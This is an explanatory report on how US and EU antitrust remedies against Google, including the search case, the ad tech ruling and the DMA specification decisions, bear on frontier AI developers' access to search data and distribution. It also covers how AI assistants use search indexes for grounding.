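# How antitrust remedies against dominant platforms affect competition among frontier AI developers

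## What do antitrust remedies against platforms have to do with AI developers?

Antitrust law limits what a dominant company may do to keep rivals out of its market. When a company breaks that law, a court can order a remedy meant to restore competition. The court may forbid a type of contract, make the company share something with its rivals, or force it to sell part of itself. The largest recent cases concern Google. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, and in 2025 ordered it to loosen the deals that make it the default search engine on phones and browsers and to share search data with competitors. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, spelled out Google's duties on data sharing and device access under a different kind of law. Both sets of orders cover AI chatbots and assistants as well as search engines, so they affect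 the companies that build AI models.

How much antitrust remedies against platforms affect AI developers depends on what those developers need. To make a model, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available) needs computing power, skilled researchers, the capital to pay for both, and a huge amount of training data. To make a product that people use every day, it also needs fresh information, because a model on its own has no information about events after its training data ends. It also needs a way to reach users, such as a button on the phone, a place in the browser, or a voice command that opens the product.

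Platform remedies mainly affect AI developers' access to fresh information and to users. This is because a US court has to fit its remedy to the offence, and Google's offence concerned distribution and the data that distribution brings in. The enforcers in the search case also sought measures related to capital and training data. They wanted Google to report certain investments and to give website publishers more say over how Google uses their content. The judge refused both requests because he saw no link to Google's offence. None of the measures he ordered concerns chips or hiring.

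Google is also a frontier developer, with its Gemini models. A remedy can therefore help a rival AI company by giving it something Google has, or by stopping Google from using its position in search to promote Gemini.

### How Google kept its search monopoly

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, makes it illegal to monopolise a market. Enforcers must prove that a company has monopoly power in a definable market and that it gained or kept this power by exclusionary conduct, which means shutting out rivals by some means other than being better or cheaper. A company that becomes a monopoly only because customers prefer its product has not broken the law. Lawyers call it monopoly maintenance when a company uses exclusionary conduct to keep a monopoly it already has, and this was the charge against Google.

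The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Google in two markets: general search services (ordinary web search engines) and general search text ads (the paid links that appear with the results). The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies summarizes that ruling.

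Google's illegal conduct was a set of contracts. For more than a decade, it paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default, the one a device or browser uses unless the user changes it. The payments came to tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Mehta found that default positions were the most efficient way for a search engine to reach people, though not the only one (anyone can type in a rival's address), and Google's contracts kept rivals out of those positions.

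The contracts left rivals with fewer users and therefore less of the data they needed to improve. A search engine learns from what users search for, which results they see and which ones they click. The industry calls this accumulated data "scale." An engine with few users has little data for ranking results, especially for unusual queries, which it may never have received before. The contracts also discouraged new entrants, who had little reason to spend billions on a search engine when the best ways to reach users were already taken.

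Google collected more queries than anyone else and earned monopoly profits on its text ads, without worrying that a rival would replace it as the default. Mehta wrote that the agreements "froze" the search market.

Google rejects this account. It told the appeals court that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" Google because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most advertising revenue, according to a brief covered in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argues on Google's behalf that people use Google because they want to.

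The charge against Google is that its exclusive contracts kept rivals from getting the queries they would have needed to catch up. Google may well have had the better product when it signed many of these contracts, but that doesn't fully answer the charge. If Mehta is right, the contracts caused some of Google's lead in quality. It is very hard to say how much, since nobody has observed a search market without the contracts. This also makes it hard to say how strong a remedy should be.

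### What a remedy may aim at

After finding that a company broke antitrust law, a judge must still decide what remedy to order. US precedent recognises several aims. A remedy may end the illegal conduct and keep it from recurring in the same or a related form. It may take away the advantages the company gained by breaking the law. It may also reopen the market. In *International Salt* (1947), the Supreme Court wrote that a remedy should "pry open to competition a market that has been closed".

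These aims can lead to quite different orders. If Google only had to stop signing exclusive contracts, rivals could compete for the default positions, but they would have a weaker engine and less money, both partly because of the old contracts. For this reason, the enforcers argued that prohibiting such contracts alone would preserve the status quo. The states have since argued that unless the appeals court bans payments for default status, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google said that it had already removed the offending terms from its contracts, that a prohibition was the only legally appropriate remedy, and that three years would be enough. The enforcers wanted up to ten years, and Mehta settled on six.

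Lawyers divide antitrust remedies into behavioural and structural ones. A behavioural remedy requires or forbids certain conduct but leaves the company whole. A structural remedy, or divestiture, forces the company to sell part of its business.

Some behavioural remedies are prohibitions. Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. This is fairly easy to police because someone can read the contracts. Other remedies are affirmative duties, which need much more supervision. Google must give qualifying rivals some data from its search index (its searchable store of web pages) and some records of how users interact with its results. It must also offer to syndicate its search results and search ads to them for use in their products. Each duty raises questions about price, format, timing and who qualifies,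 and Google has a strong incentive to answer them narrowly.

Mehta set up a Technical Committee of experts to help enforce the remedies order, but disputes have still arisen. By late October 2026, Google was complaining to the court that the enforcers wanted unreasonable measures that went beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Divestiture is attractive because a court can mostly stop supervising once the sale is complete, since the new owner has its own reasons to compete. But a sale is very hard to undo if the court was wrong to order it. In the search case, the enforcers wanted Google to sell Chrome and wanted to leave open a later sale of Android, its phone operating system. Judge Mehta refused both and wrote that the enforcers had overreached, since Google had not used either asset to impose the illegal restraints.

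Judges are cautious here partly because choosing a remedy requires forecasting. Mehta admitted he had no expertise in the engineering of generative AI, and called predicting the future "not exactly a judge's forte". He still had to make some predictions, because one purpose of the remedies is to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to AI products.

### Why the European orders have a different basis

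The EU issued its July 2026 orders to Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places standing duties on gatekeepers, the very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The orders therefore did not require proof that Google had broken the law. The Commission designated Google's search engine, Android, Chrome and several other Google services under the DMA on 6 September 2023, and Google has had to comply in full since 7 March 2024. Article 6(7) requires Google to offer effective interoperability with Android, so that a rival's product can use the same phone functions as Google's own. Article 6(11) requires it to give other search engines access to anonymised search data.

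These duties are so general that there is plenty to dispute about what counts as meeting them. The European Commission can settle some of these disputes with a specification decision, which is binding and spells out how a gatekeeper must carry out a particular duty. It issued two on 16 July 2026, one on search data and one on AI assistants on Android, and announced both in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Specification is separate from a non-compliance investigation, so the Commission does not decide whether Google has obeyed the DMA so far and cannot impose a fine at the end. Google can still challenge the decisions in court.

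This route looks much faster than US litigation, although the EU's lead is smaller than it first appears. The Commission opened both proceedings on 27 January 2026 and finished in less than six months, while the US search case took almost five years from complaint to remedies opinion. But by the time the Commission finished, Google's duty to share search data had already applied for more than two years, and the Commission considered Google's offer under it ineffective. Google does not have to start sharing data on the new terms until January 2027.

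The different legal basis also changes what an authority can demand. A US remedy must address a proven violation, while a DMA duty is based on the platform's position in the market. Mehta declined to order choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine, partly because under precedent, courts should avoid remedies that dictate product design. The Commission's Android decision does dictate product design, by requiring that users be able to wake a rival assistant with a voice command, much as they do with "Hey Google", and have it carry out tasks in other apps. The US judgment expires after six years, and its remedies will end if the appeals court overturns the finding against Google. The DMA's duties have no such end date and do not depend on a finding of this kind.

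The EU also has ordinary competition law, under which the Commission must prove an abuse. Its case on Google's advertising technology and its inquiry into WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, both fall under that law.

### Where the cases stand

| Proceeding | Legal basis | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| US search case against Google | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Liability ruling 5 August 2024; remedies opinion 2 September 2025; terms of the final judgment settled December 2025. Both sides have appealed. No argument date as of 21 October 2026. |
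| US ad tech case against Google | Sherman Act, Sections 1 and 2 | Liability ruling 17 April 2025. In September 2026 the court refused divestiture and ordered behavioural remedies. Google is contesting the case on appeal. |
| EU decision on Google search data | DMA, Article 6(11) | Opened 27 January 2026; decided 16 July 2026. Sharing starts January 2027. |
| EU decision on AI assistants on Android | DMA, Article 6(7) | Opened 27 January 2026; decided 16 July 2026. Users get the changes from July 2027. |
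| EU inquiry into WhatsApp | EU competition law | In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's terms for rival AI chatbots. |

The ad tech case, which concerns the software that auctions advertising space on websites, has the least to do with AI. It matters here mostly because a court refused for the second time to break Google up. Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Virginia, rejected the enforcers' request that Google sell AdX, its ad exchange, and DFP, the tool publishers use to manage their ad space. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reported a 30-day deadline for the final judgment. By late October, publishers suing Google in New York were arguing that Google's appeal should not delay their trial (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

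People disagree about how much that ruling changes. The Department of Justice (2026) called it substantial relief and pointed to an order that Google integrate its products closely with those of rivals. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the search and ad tech rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, noted that the Commission, looking at the same conduct, had concluded that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have tried three times to break up major technology companies and lost each time.

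The search case is before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause on some of the remedies during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own notices on 3 February, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In its statement of issues, Google (2026) contests all the main steps of the case: that it had monopoly power, that it kept this power by exclusionary conduct, and that the remedies were lawful and supported by enough evidence. It objects to the remedies on data sharing and syndication, and to the inclusion of generative AI products.

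The enforcers' cross-appeal is much narrower. They no longer seek the sale of Chrome and argue only that Mehta used the wrong legal framework when he declined to ban payments for default placement, letting other considerations outrank effective relief. Google responds to the case as a whole by arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (October brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

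In early October, both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to give the case priority and hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The Department of Justice's final brief, filed on 21 October, was still marked "oral argument not yet scheduled". Bloomberg's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) estimates that the D.C. Circuit takes about a year from notice of appeal to decision, which would mean a decision in January 2027. That looks optimistic if argument comes in December at the earliest.

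The outcome of the appeal matters a good deal to AI developers. If the court overturns liability, they lose every benefit the US remedies offer them. If it upholds liability but strikes out the AI provisions, search rivals keep their remedies, but the judgment would no longer stop Google from seeking exclusive deals for Gemini. If the enforcers win their cross-appeal, the question of default payments reopens, which could change the terms on which rival assistants compete for placement on phones. OpenAI and Microsoft have filed briefs in the appeal as outside parties, as have Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, which distribute Google's search engine.

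## Why did a case about search engines come to cover AI chatbots?

The October 2020 complaint, filed two years before ChatGPT launched, was about search engines and search ads. Some of the government's early claims concerned Google's voice assistant, but Mehta ruled for Google on those in 2023, before the trial. The trial ran from September to November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch, but no witness testified that generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code) was a near-term threat to search engines.

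AI had become an issue in the case by the time the parties argued about remedies. In October 2024 the Justice Department gave the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia an outline of the remedies it might seek, writing that AI was "not a substitute for general search" but would probably become an important feature of it, as quoted in AI Now Institute's *The Elephant in the Room in the Google Search Case*. When the remedies hearing opened on 22 April 2025, the first witness presented generative AI as an emerging competitor to search engines. Over the next three weeks the court heard nearly 50 witnesses, including executives from OpenAI, Apple, Google and Perplexity, a startup that sells an AI "answer machine". Judge Mehta later wrote that the "emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case".

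The hearing gave him two reasons to care about chatbots. One was that they might finally compete with Google. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. When a lawyer asked who could seriously compete to be Safari's default, Cue said "I don't think the incumbents can do it" and pointed to companies like Perplexity and OpenAI.

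The other reason was that Google might do to rival chatbots what it had done to rival search engines. In January 2025 it began paying Samsung to preinstall the Gemini app and to make Gemini the assistant that opens when a user holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy research centre, cited testimony that the sums were "enormous". Unlike the old search contracts, the Samsung deal was not exclusive. But some of Google's search contracts had also limited what phone makers and carriers could do with rival assistants, and Google waived those terms for three Android partners only weeks before the hearing.

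Mehta relied on both of these reasons, but they raise different legal questions. If chatbots threaten Google's search monopoly, then helping them is a way to restore competition in search, which is the purpose of the case. If the worry is that Google will come to dominate chatbots, the court is protecting a market in which nobody has proved a violation.

### The legal basis for covering AI

Under Supreme Court precedent, a judge may forbid acts "of the same type or class" as the illegal ones. Google had already conceded that this covered the way it distributes Gemini and Google Assistant, and its own proposed judgment included both products. Under that proposal, Google could not make a phone maker install Gemini in order to get the Play Store, Google's app store, and it could not pay a wireless carrier on condition that the carrier leave out ChatGPT.

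Mehta accepted these terms but extended their coverage of AI products. Google's draft would have let browser developers promote rival search engines but did not mention rival AI products, so he added them. He specified that Google could not get exclusivity for its AI products on Apple devices. He also told the parties to fix a definition that would have excluded any new AI product Google launched while the judgment was in force.

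The data-sharing and syndication remedies needed more justification, because they oblige Google to help AI companies. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolised and unrelated to the theory on which it had lost.

Mehta's first reason was that chatbots and search engines do overlapping jobs. He considered the capacity "to fulfill a broad array of informational needs" a defining feature of both. Many chatbots also retrieve information much as a search engine does, through grounding, which means looking up documents, often search results, before answering. The overlap is only partial, since chatbots also generate new content and people still use search engines to get to a particular website. But Mehta thought it was enough to make chatbots a potential threat to Google's monopoly.

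He then turned to the Microsoft case. Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly against middleware, meaning programs such as the Netscape browser that ran on several operating systems and could have made Windows less important. By the time a court settled the remedies in 2002, part of the threat to Windows came from servers and network computing, which were not middleware in the sense used at the liability stage. The court found that these newer technologies could play a similar role and had a reasonable chance of loosening Microsoft's hold, so it ordered Microsoft to disclose technical information that would help them work with Windows. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in 2004 and is now hearing Google's appeal, which makes the decision a useful precedent for the enforcers.

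Google cited Branch, a company with search-related technology, as a counterexample from the same case. In the liability ruling, Mehta had refused to find that Google's contracts held Branch back. He replied that Branch's chief executive had said its product did not overlap with web search, whereas the evidence "overwhelmingly" indicated that chatbots did.

The enforcers' draft offered Google's data to companies with a plan to compete "in" the search or search-ad markets, which might have excluded chatbot makers. Mehta changed "in" to "in or with" and added providers of generative AI products to the definition of a competitor, so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. They must still show a plan to compete in or with those markets, which would presumably be harder for a developer that only licensed its models to businesses.

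Google kept contesting the scope after the ruling, and its *Brief in Support of Entry of Its Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) called the enforcers' proposals on AI products "vastly overbroad". The final judgment nonetheless counts any provider of a generative AI product in the United States as a competitor, according to a 2026 filing by the U.S. Department of Justice.

### What the court found about AI competition in early 2025

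Mehta's findings on the AI market rest on evidence from the months around the hearing, including two sets of company estimates.

| Chatbot | Share of US market, December 2024 (OpenAI's estimate) | Daily queries, 28 March 2025 (Google's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 85% | 1.2 billion |
| Gemini | 7% | 140 million |
| Claude | 3% | not given |
| Meta AI | not given | over 200 million |
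| Grok | not given | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | not given | 50 million |
| Perplexity | part of the remaining 5% or so, with Microsoft's Copilot | 30 million |

The two estimates do not cover the same products. OpenAI's leaves out Meta AI, which was used more than Gemini according to Google's numbers. But in both, ChatGPT was far ahead and Google's chatbot was a small player.

Mehta called the field "highly competitive". One witness said that DeepSeek, from China, and xAI's Grok had risen from obscurity to the top ten models within months. Funding was plentiful. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, and Perplexity's valuation had risen from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. No company kept a lead in quality for long, and Google's models had no distinct advantage on technical benchmarks.

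Much of this testimony came from Google's own witnesses, who had an obvious interest in describing the competition as fierce. But OpenAI's witness also answered "Yes, absolutely" when asked whether the field was very competitive. The finding is easier to accept for models than for chatbots. Several companies were making models of similar quality, but one company had most of the chatbot users. That company was not Google, which was what mattered for the remedy.

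But apart from the drop in Safari searches, Mehta found little evidence that chatbots were hurting Google's search business. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google puts above its search results, had raised the number of US searches by 1.5 to 2%. People rarely used chatbots to find a particular website or to shop, and shopping queries matter a lot because advertisers pay for them. Witnesses from Google and Apple expected chatbots to move into shopping, but in early 2025 this was mostly a forecast.

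### Did AI justify milder remedies?

AI made the remedies broader, but it also made Mehta more reluctant to order the harshest ones, most clearly a ban on Google's payments for default placement. He refused the ban mainly because it could hurt the companies that receive the money and, through them, consumers. He added that allowing the payments was "more palatable" than it would have been at the end of the liability trial. Back then, Microsoft's chief executive had described internet search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone" for venture funding. By 2025, investors and technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might replace some searches. Mehta wrote that these companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors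 for distribution", and it also made him cautious about handicapping Google in a competitive new field.

Some critics overstate AI's importance to the ruling. Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief in the appeal asking for tougher remedies, call it a central part of Mehta's rationale for rejecting both a payment ban and a sale of Chrome. That is a fair, if slightly strong, reading of his decision on payments, but his reasons for refusing the Chrome sale don't depend on any assumption about AI. He refused it because the enforcers had not tied Google's dominance closely enough to its illegal conduct, had not shown that milder remedies would fail, and wanted to detach a product that depends heavily on Google's other systems.

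A better criticism is that Mehta was inconsistent about AI's effect on search. Google had argued that a ban on exclusive contracts would be enough because AI was already making search more competitive. Mehta disagreed. To his knowledge, Microsoft had gained no market share from building AI into its search engine, Bing, and Neeva, a startup with an AI-based search engine, had left the market because it could not get enough distribution. He concluded that AI "has not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics". Yet less than twenty pages later, he cited competition from AI as a reason to let the payments continue. Tech Policy Press' *US Courts Remedies Not Enough* quotes the earlier finding against him and argues that AI is unlikely to open up general search because Google is itself a leader in AI.

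The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because AI could have changed little so far and still be the best chance of change in decades. But the second passage also depends on AI companies being able to win distribution from a richer company that is free to keep paying for it. Mehta hoped they could but made no finding on the question, and he admitted that continued payments could weaken his other remedies.

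The critics also cite events since the ruling. Ramzanali and Thayer point out that Google and Apple announced in January 2026 that Gemini would power Siri, Apple's voice assistant. They add that Google gains even if its rivals win, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Economic Liberties, an advocacy group that also filed a brief, notes in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that the ban on exclusive terms took effect in February 2026 and that Google's share of US search shows no sign of shrinking. That is suggestive, but the ban had been in force for well under a year. The Siri deal is also hard to interpret, since Apple may have chosen Gemini for its quality.

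Ramzanali and Thayer also borrow an analogy from the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta. If the only supermarket in town starts selling pet food, it competes with pet shops, but it is still the only supermarket. The analogy is a good answer to the idea that competition in AI excuses a monopoly in search, but a weaker one to Mehta, who never excused the monopoly. It is also imperfect because chatbots do some of what search engines do, while pet shops don't sell groceries.

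There are legal and practical arguments for restraint. The Supreme Court has warned judges that markets often do more for consumers than court orders can, and the D.C. Circuit acknowledged in the Microsoft case that dominance in a fast-changing technology may be temporary. A payment ban could also do immediate harm. Mozilla, for example, feared that lower payments might put Firefox out of business. If chatbots are going to take users from Google anyway, a ban would cause that harm for little benefit. Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if chatbots don't draw users away.

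Others think Mehta should have been even more cautious. *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank sceptical of breaking up technology companies, argues that his reasoning on data sharing failed because he did not properly separate the scale Google gained illegally from the scale it gained legitimately. Mehta had considered a version of this objection and found no precedent that required him to separate the two.

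Much of this disagreement is about whether a court can safely wait. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) warns that the opportunity AI has created "may well close" if Google keeps buying defaults. It is also unclear how easily Mehta could change the judgment later, which makes his caution harder to defend. Google argues that he may modify it only if circumstances change, and he has not decided whether that is right. If it is, he might not be able to reopen the question if the search market stayed the same, even though that would show his hope was misplaced.

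### What each side argues about AI on appeal

In its appeal, Google wants generative AI companies such as OpenAI excluded from receiving its data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). As the U.S. Department of Justice describes the argument, Google accepts that a remedy can reach products outside the monopolised market if this restores competition within that market. But it says the Microsoft precedent does not fit, because chatbots do not help other search engines compete with Google in the way that middleware could help rival operating systems compete with Windows.

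The department's first reply is that chatbots can help search engines, because people could come to start searches from products such as Gemini and Copilot. The evidence for this is weak. Mehta found that it had not fully happened and that the Gemini app sent little traffic to Google Search. The second reply, which is much better, is that chatbots may compete with Google directly, so the case for including them is stronger than it was for middleware.

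The department also says Google cannot consistently accept limits on its AI contracts while rejecting every other AI remedy. Google could answer that a ban on exclusive contracts only stops it from repeating its offence, while data sharing helps companies whose products did not exist for most of the years when the illegal contracts were in force. The department responds that AI companies entering search lack scale, as any other newcomer does, and that the contracts helped to cause this. The appeals court will ask only whether the remedy is "a reasonable method of eliminating the consequences of the illegal conduct", which gives Mehta considerable discretion.

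The department's cross-appeal on payments also challenges Mehta's reasoning about AI. The department wants him to apply the framework from *du Pont*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision. Under that framework, a judge must first decide which remedies would restore competition and may weigh hardship to others only when choosing among those. The department says Mehta never decided whether his remedies would work without a payment ban and instead offered only "hope" about AI.

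The department argues that chatbots threaten Google enough to deserve its data, but that the threat is still too small to make a payment ban unnecessary. These positions are consistent if chatbots are promising competitors that Google could still shut out. Google's positions are harder to reconcile, because it told Mehta that AI was making search more competitive and must now persuade the appeals court that AI companies are too far removed from search to share in the remedy.

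## Why do AI assistants need a search index?

AI companies want Google's search data because a language model cannot look anything up by itself. A developer trains the model on huge amounts of text, mostly public web pages, by having it predict the next word and adjusting its internal numbers after each attempt. The finished model reproduces patterns and many facts from that text, but it does not keep a copy of the pages.

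A model's training data doesn't include anything that happened after the developer collected the text. Retraining takes weeks or months and costs a lot, according to expert testimony before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, so it can't keep a model current with daily news. Models are also less reliable on rare facts. Abraham Lincoln's year of birth appears many times in the training data, while the founding year of a village library appears perhaps once, so a model is much more likely to get the first right. A model can also lose facts that were in its training data. When it lacks a fact, it may produce a plausible but false answer, which the industry calls a hallucination.

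### One question, step by step

Grounding deals with both problems by giving the model text to read when a user asks a question. Suppose that in mid-November 2026 someone asks an assistant whether Google has won its lawsuit against SerpApi, a small company that copies Google's search results and sells them. The right answer is no. A federal judge threw out Google's claims in July and dismissed what remained on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). The case was not quite over, because the judge gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint, according to Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026).

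The assistant must first run a search. ChatGPT does so for most requests for information, but not all, according to testimony by Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, cited in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). Without a search, the model's answer about a ruling missing from its training data would be a guess.

If the model does search, it turns the question into a query. Microsoft says that Copilot, for example, writes a short query based on the user's prompt and sends it to Bing. A vague query can lead to the wrong case. "SerpApi lawsuit ruling" would also match Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court in that suit let most of Reddit's claims go ahead. An assistant that confused the two cases would report that SerpApi was losing.

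The query then goes to a search index, which returns candidate pages. Older systems mostly match words. Newer ones also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a headline about a "scraping suit" being thrown out can match a question about who won. But the index can return only pages that a crawler (a program that visits and copies pages) has already found. If the crawler last visited the legal news in August, the newest page in the index might be *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026), and the assistant would say that Google's revised case was still pending.

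A ranking system puts the candidate pages in order. Eddy Cue of Apple described a model reading the first ten links, and such a model would never read a page ranked fortieth. An article about the July ruling could easily outrank one about the November ruling because it has had more time to collect links and clicks.

Next, software selects passages from the top pages and adds them to the prompt. It often leaves out the rest of each page, since longer prompts are slower and cost more. A bad selection can change the meaning. PPC Land reported that the July order dismissed some claims outright and let Google try to revive others. If the prompt includes only the part about the dismissed claims, an assistant asked in July will probably say that the whole case is over.

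The model then writes its answer, with links to the pages it used so that users can check the answer. It can still misread those pages, and Mehta noted that grounding reduces hallucinations without eliminating them.

Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* (2026) argues that search errors do more harm when an AI assistant uses the results than when a person does. A person can spot a poor result and scroll past it, but missing or stale text becomes an error in the model's reasoning. Microsoft sells grounding, so it has an interest in saying this, and the paper gives no figures for how often this happens. Still, the argument seems right for pages missing from the index, because an assistant can fix a bad query by searching again but can't retrieve a page that the crawler never found.

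### Training text, search indexes and user data

The pages a developer trains a model on, the index an assistant searches and the records of what users click are different things, although much of the training material and the index comes from the same websites.

A model learns language and general knowledge from training text, which the developer gathers in advance and clears of spam, duplicates and other unhelpful material. Google trains Gemini partly on pages from its own crawler. Other developers can use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but according to an internal Google document, that archive held just over 3 billion documents and was much smaller than Google's main collection.

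A search index is useful only if its owner keeps updating it. It has to record where each page is, what it contains and when the crawler last visited. Most of the web is not worth including. Google extracts about a trillion links, then removes duplicates to leave about 100 billion for possible indexing.

User-interaction data, the record of searches and clicks, helps Google rank pages and decide how often to crawl them. A Google witness testified that the company does not use this data to pre-train its base Gemini models. Ranking quality also depends on more than the amount of data. Google trained RankEmbed, an AI ranking model, on a hundredth of the data used for its earlier ranking models, and RankEmbed gave better results.

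If a court gives OpenAI part of Google's index data, ChatGPT might become better at answering questions about last week's news or a small town's bus service, but the data will not make OpenAI's next model better at mathematics or programming.

### What Google gives Gemini and sells to others

Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, which uses ranking signals from RankEmbed to produce a short, ordered list of web results. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than Google's main search engine, which makes it faster but its results worse. Google presumably accepts the lower quality because chatbot users are waiting for an answer.

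Other companies cannot buy FastSearch directly, but Google includes it in Vertex AI, a cloud product that customers can use to ground their own models in Google's search results. Customers get information from the results but not the ranked results themselves, because Google wants to protect its intellectual property. Without the ranked list, they can't easily compare Google's results with those from their own index or reorder the pages.

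The Gemini app also uses Vertex, but it can draw on parts of other Google Search features that outside customers don't get. One of these features is the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things, with 500 billion connections among them.

Mehta refused the enforcers' request to make Google supply FastSearch results to rivals, reasoning that the results would not help search engines improve and that Google offers no such service now. He recognised that FastSearch is mainly for grounding AI products, but said the enforcers had not asked him to bar Google from refusing to sell Vertex to a rival. It is odd that a ruling so concerned with AI lets chatbot makers qualify for Google's ordinary search results but not for the version Google built for chatbots.

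### Licensing, building and scraping

A developer without a search engine can license results from a company that has one, build its own index, or buy results that another company has scraped from Google (copied automatically without Google's permission). OpenAI appears to have done all three.

In 2023, OpenAI began by licensing other companies' search results to ground ChatGPT's answers. When it launched ChatGPT search the next year, it named Bing as one supplier but did not disclose the others, according to Fortune (2024).

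Also in 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search API, which would let OpenAI's software send queries to Google's. OpenAI argued that access would let it "provide a better product to users", but Google declined. Turley testified that Google had no incentive to work with a rival in generative AI, and that OpenAI still had "significant quality issues" with its other suppliers. This account comes from the US Department of Justice, which was arguing against Google, but it rests on Turley's testimony and OpenAI's correspondence. Mehta cited the same quality problems as the reason OpenAI had to build an index.

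However, Google agreed to provide Meta with a search API for grounding its models, even though Meta AI was also ahead of Gemini in daily queries. Turley's explanation may still be right if Google saw ChatGPT, which was much further ahead, as a bigger threat.

Mehta identified two US suppliers of syndicated search results besides Google, Microsoft and Brave (a small browser and search company). According to Search Engine Land, Microsoft's current product for AI developers is Web IQ, which runs on Bing's index. Microsoft's *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises* lists web searches at $7 per 1,000.

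Small developers can easily afford Microsoft's list price for web search, but it becomes expensive for a very large one. At that price, one search for each of the 1.2 billion daily queries that Google attributed to ChatGPT in March 2025 would cost about $8.4 million a day, or $3 billion a year. OpenAI's actual bill is surely far lower, because many queries need no search and large customers can negotiate, but the estimate helps explain why a company of that size would want its own index.

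Licensing also leaves a developer dependent on its supplier. Microsoft withdrew its Bing Search APIs in 2025. Baeke, a developer who had used them, complains in *Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ* (2026) that they had worked with any software, whereas the replacements worked only with agents on Foundry, Microsoft's own AI platform. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced Web IQ, which has no such restriction. It opened the service to all Azure cloud customers outside China, at lower prices, on 17 November, according to Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026). Licences can also limit what a buyer does with search results. Microsoft's contract with Yahoo, for example, restricts using them to train algorithms.

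Building an index avoids these problems, and a basic one is relatively inexpensive. Perplexity built its index for $10 million. At Web IQ's list price, the same amount would buy about 1.4 billion searches, which would last Perplexity roughly seven weeks if it ran one for each of the 30 million daily queries Google attributed to it in 2025. This comparison understates the cost of an index, however, because the $10 million does not cover the continuing cost of crawling and answering queries. Perplexity also still relied on outside companies for ranking signals, some of which came from Google.

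Unusual queries are the hardest for a new search index to cover. Search companies call this the "80–20 problem". A company can build an index that answers 80% of queries fairly quickly, but the remaining 20% depend on obscure pages that the company may not know about. Brave needed about two years to serve all its results from its own index. Neeva, a search startup that failed, reached 60% of queries within three years. OpenAI's initial goal was 80%. Turley told the court that he would want to reconsider the strategy if OpenAI could not build an index it was proud of within five years.

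Some websites also allow Google's crawler but block others. A Google witness said this was not very common, and Mehta found little evidence of how often it happens. Cue thought AI companies were the most likely challengers for Safari's default. He thought their models were already good enough and that their small indexes were the main thing holding them back.

According to Novaknown, SerpApi scrapes Google by sending it automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users, and its customers include Perplexity and Nvidia. Customers risk losing access to the results if Google blocks the scraper or persuades a court to stop it.

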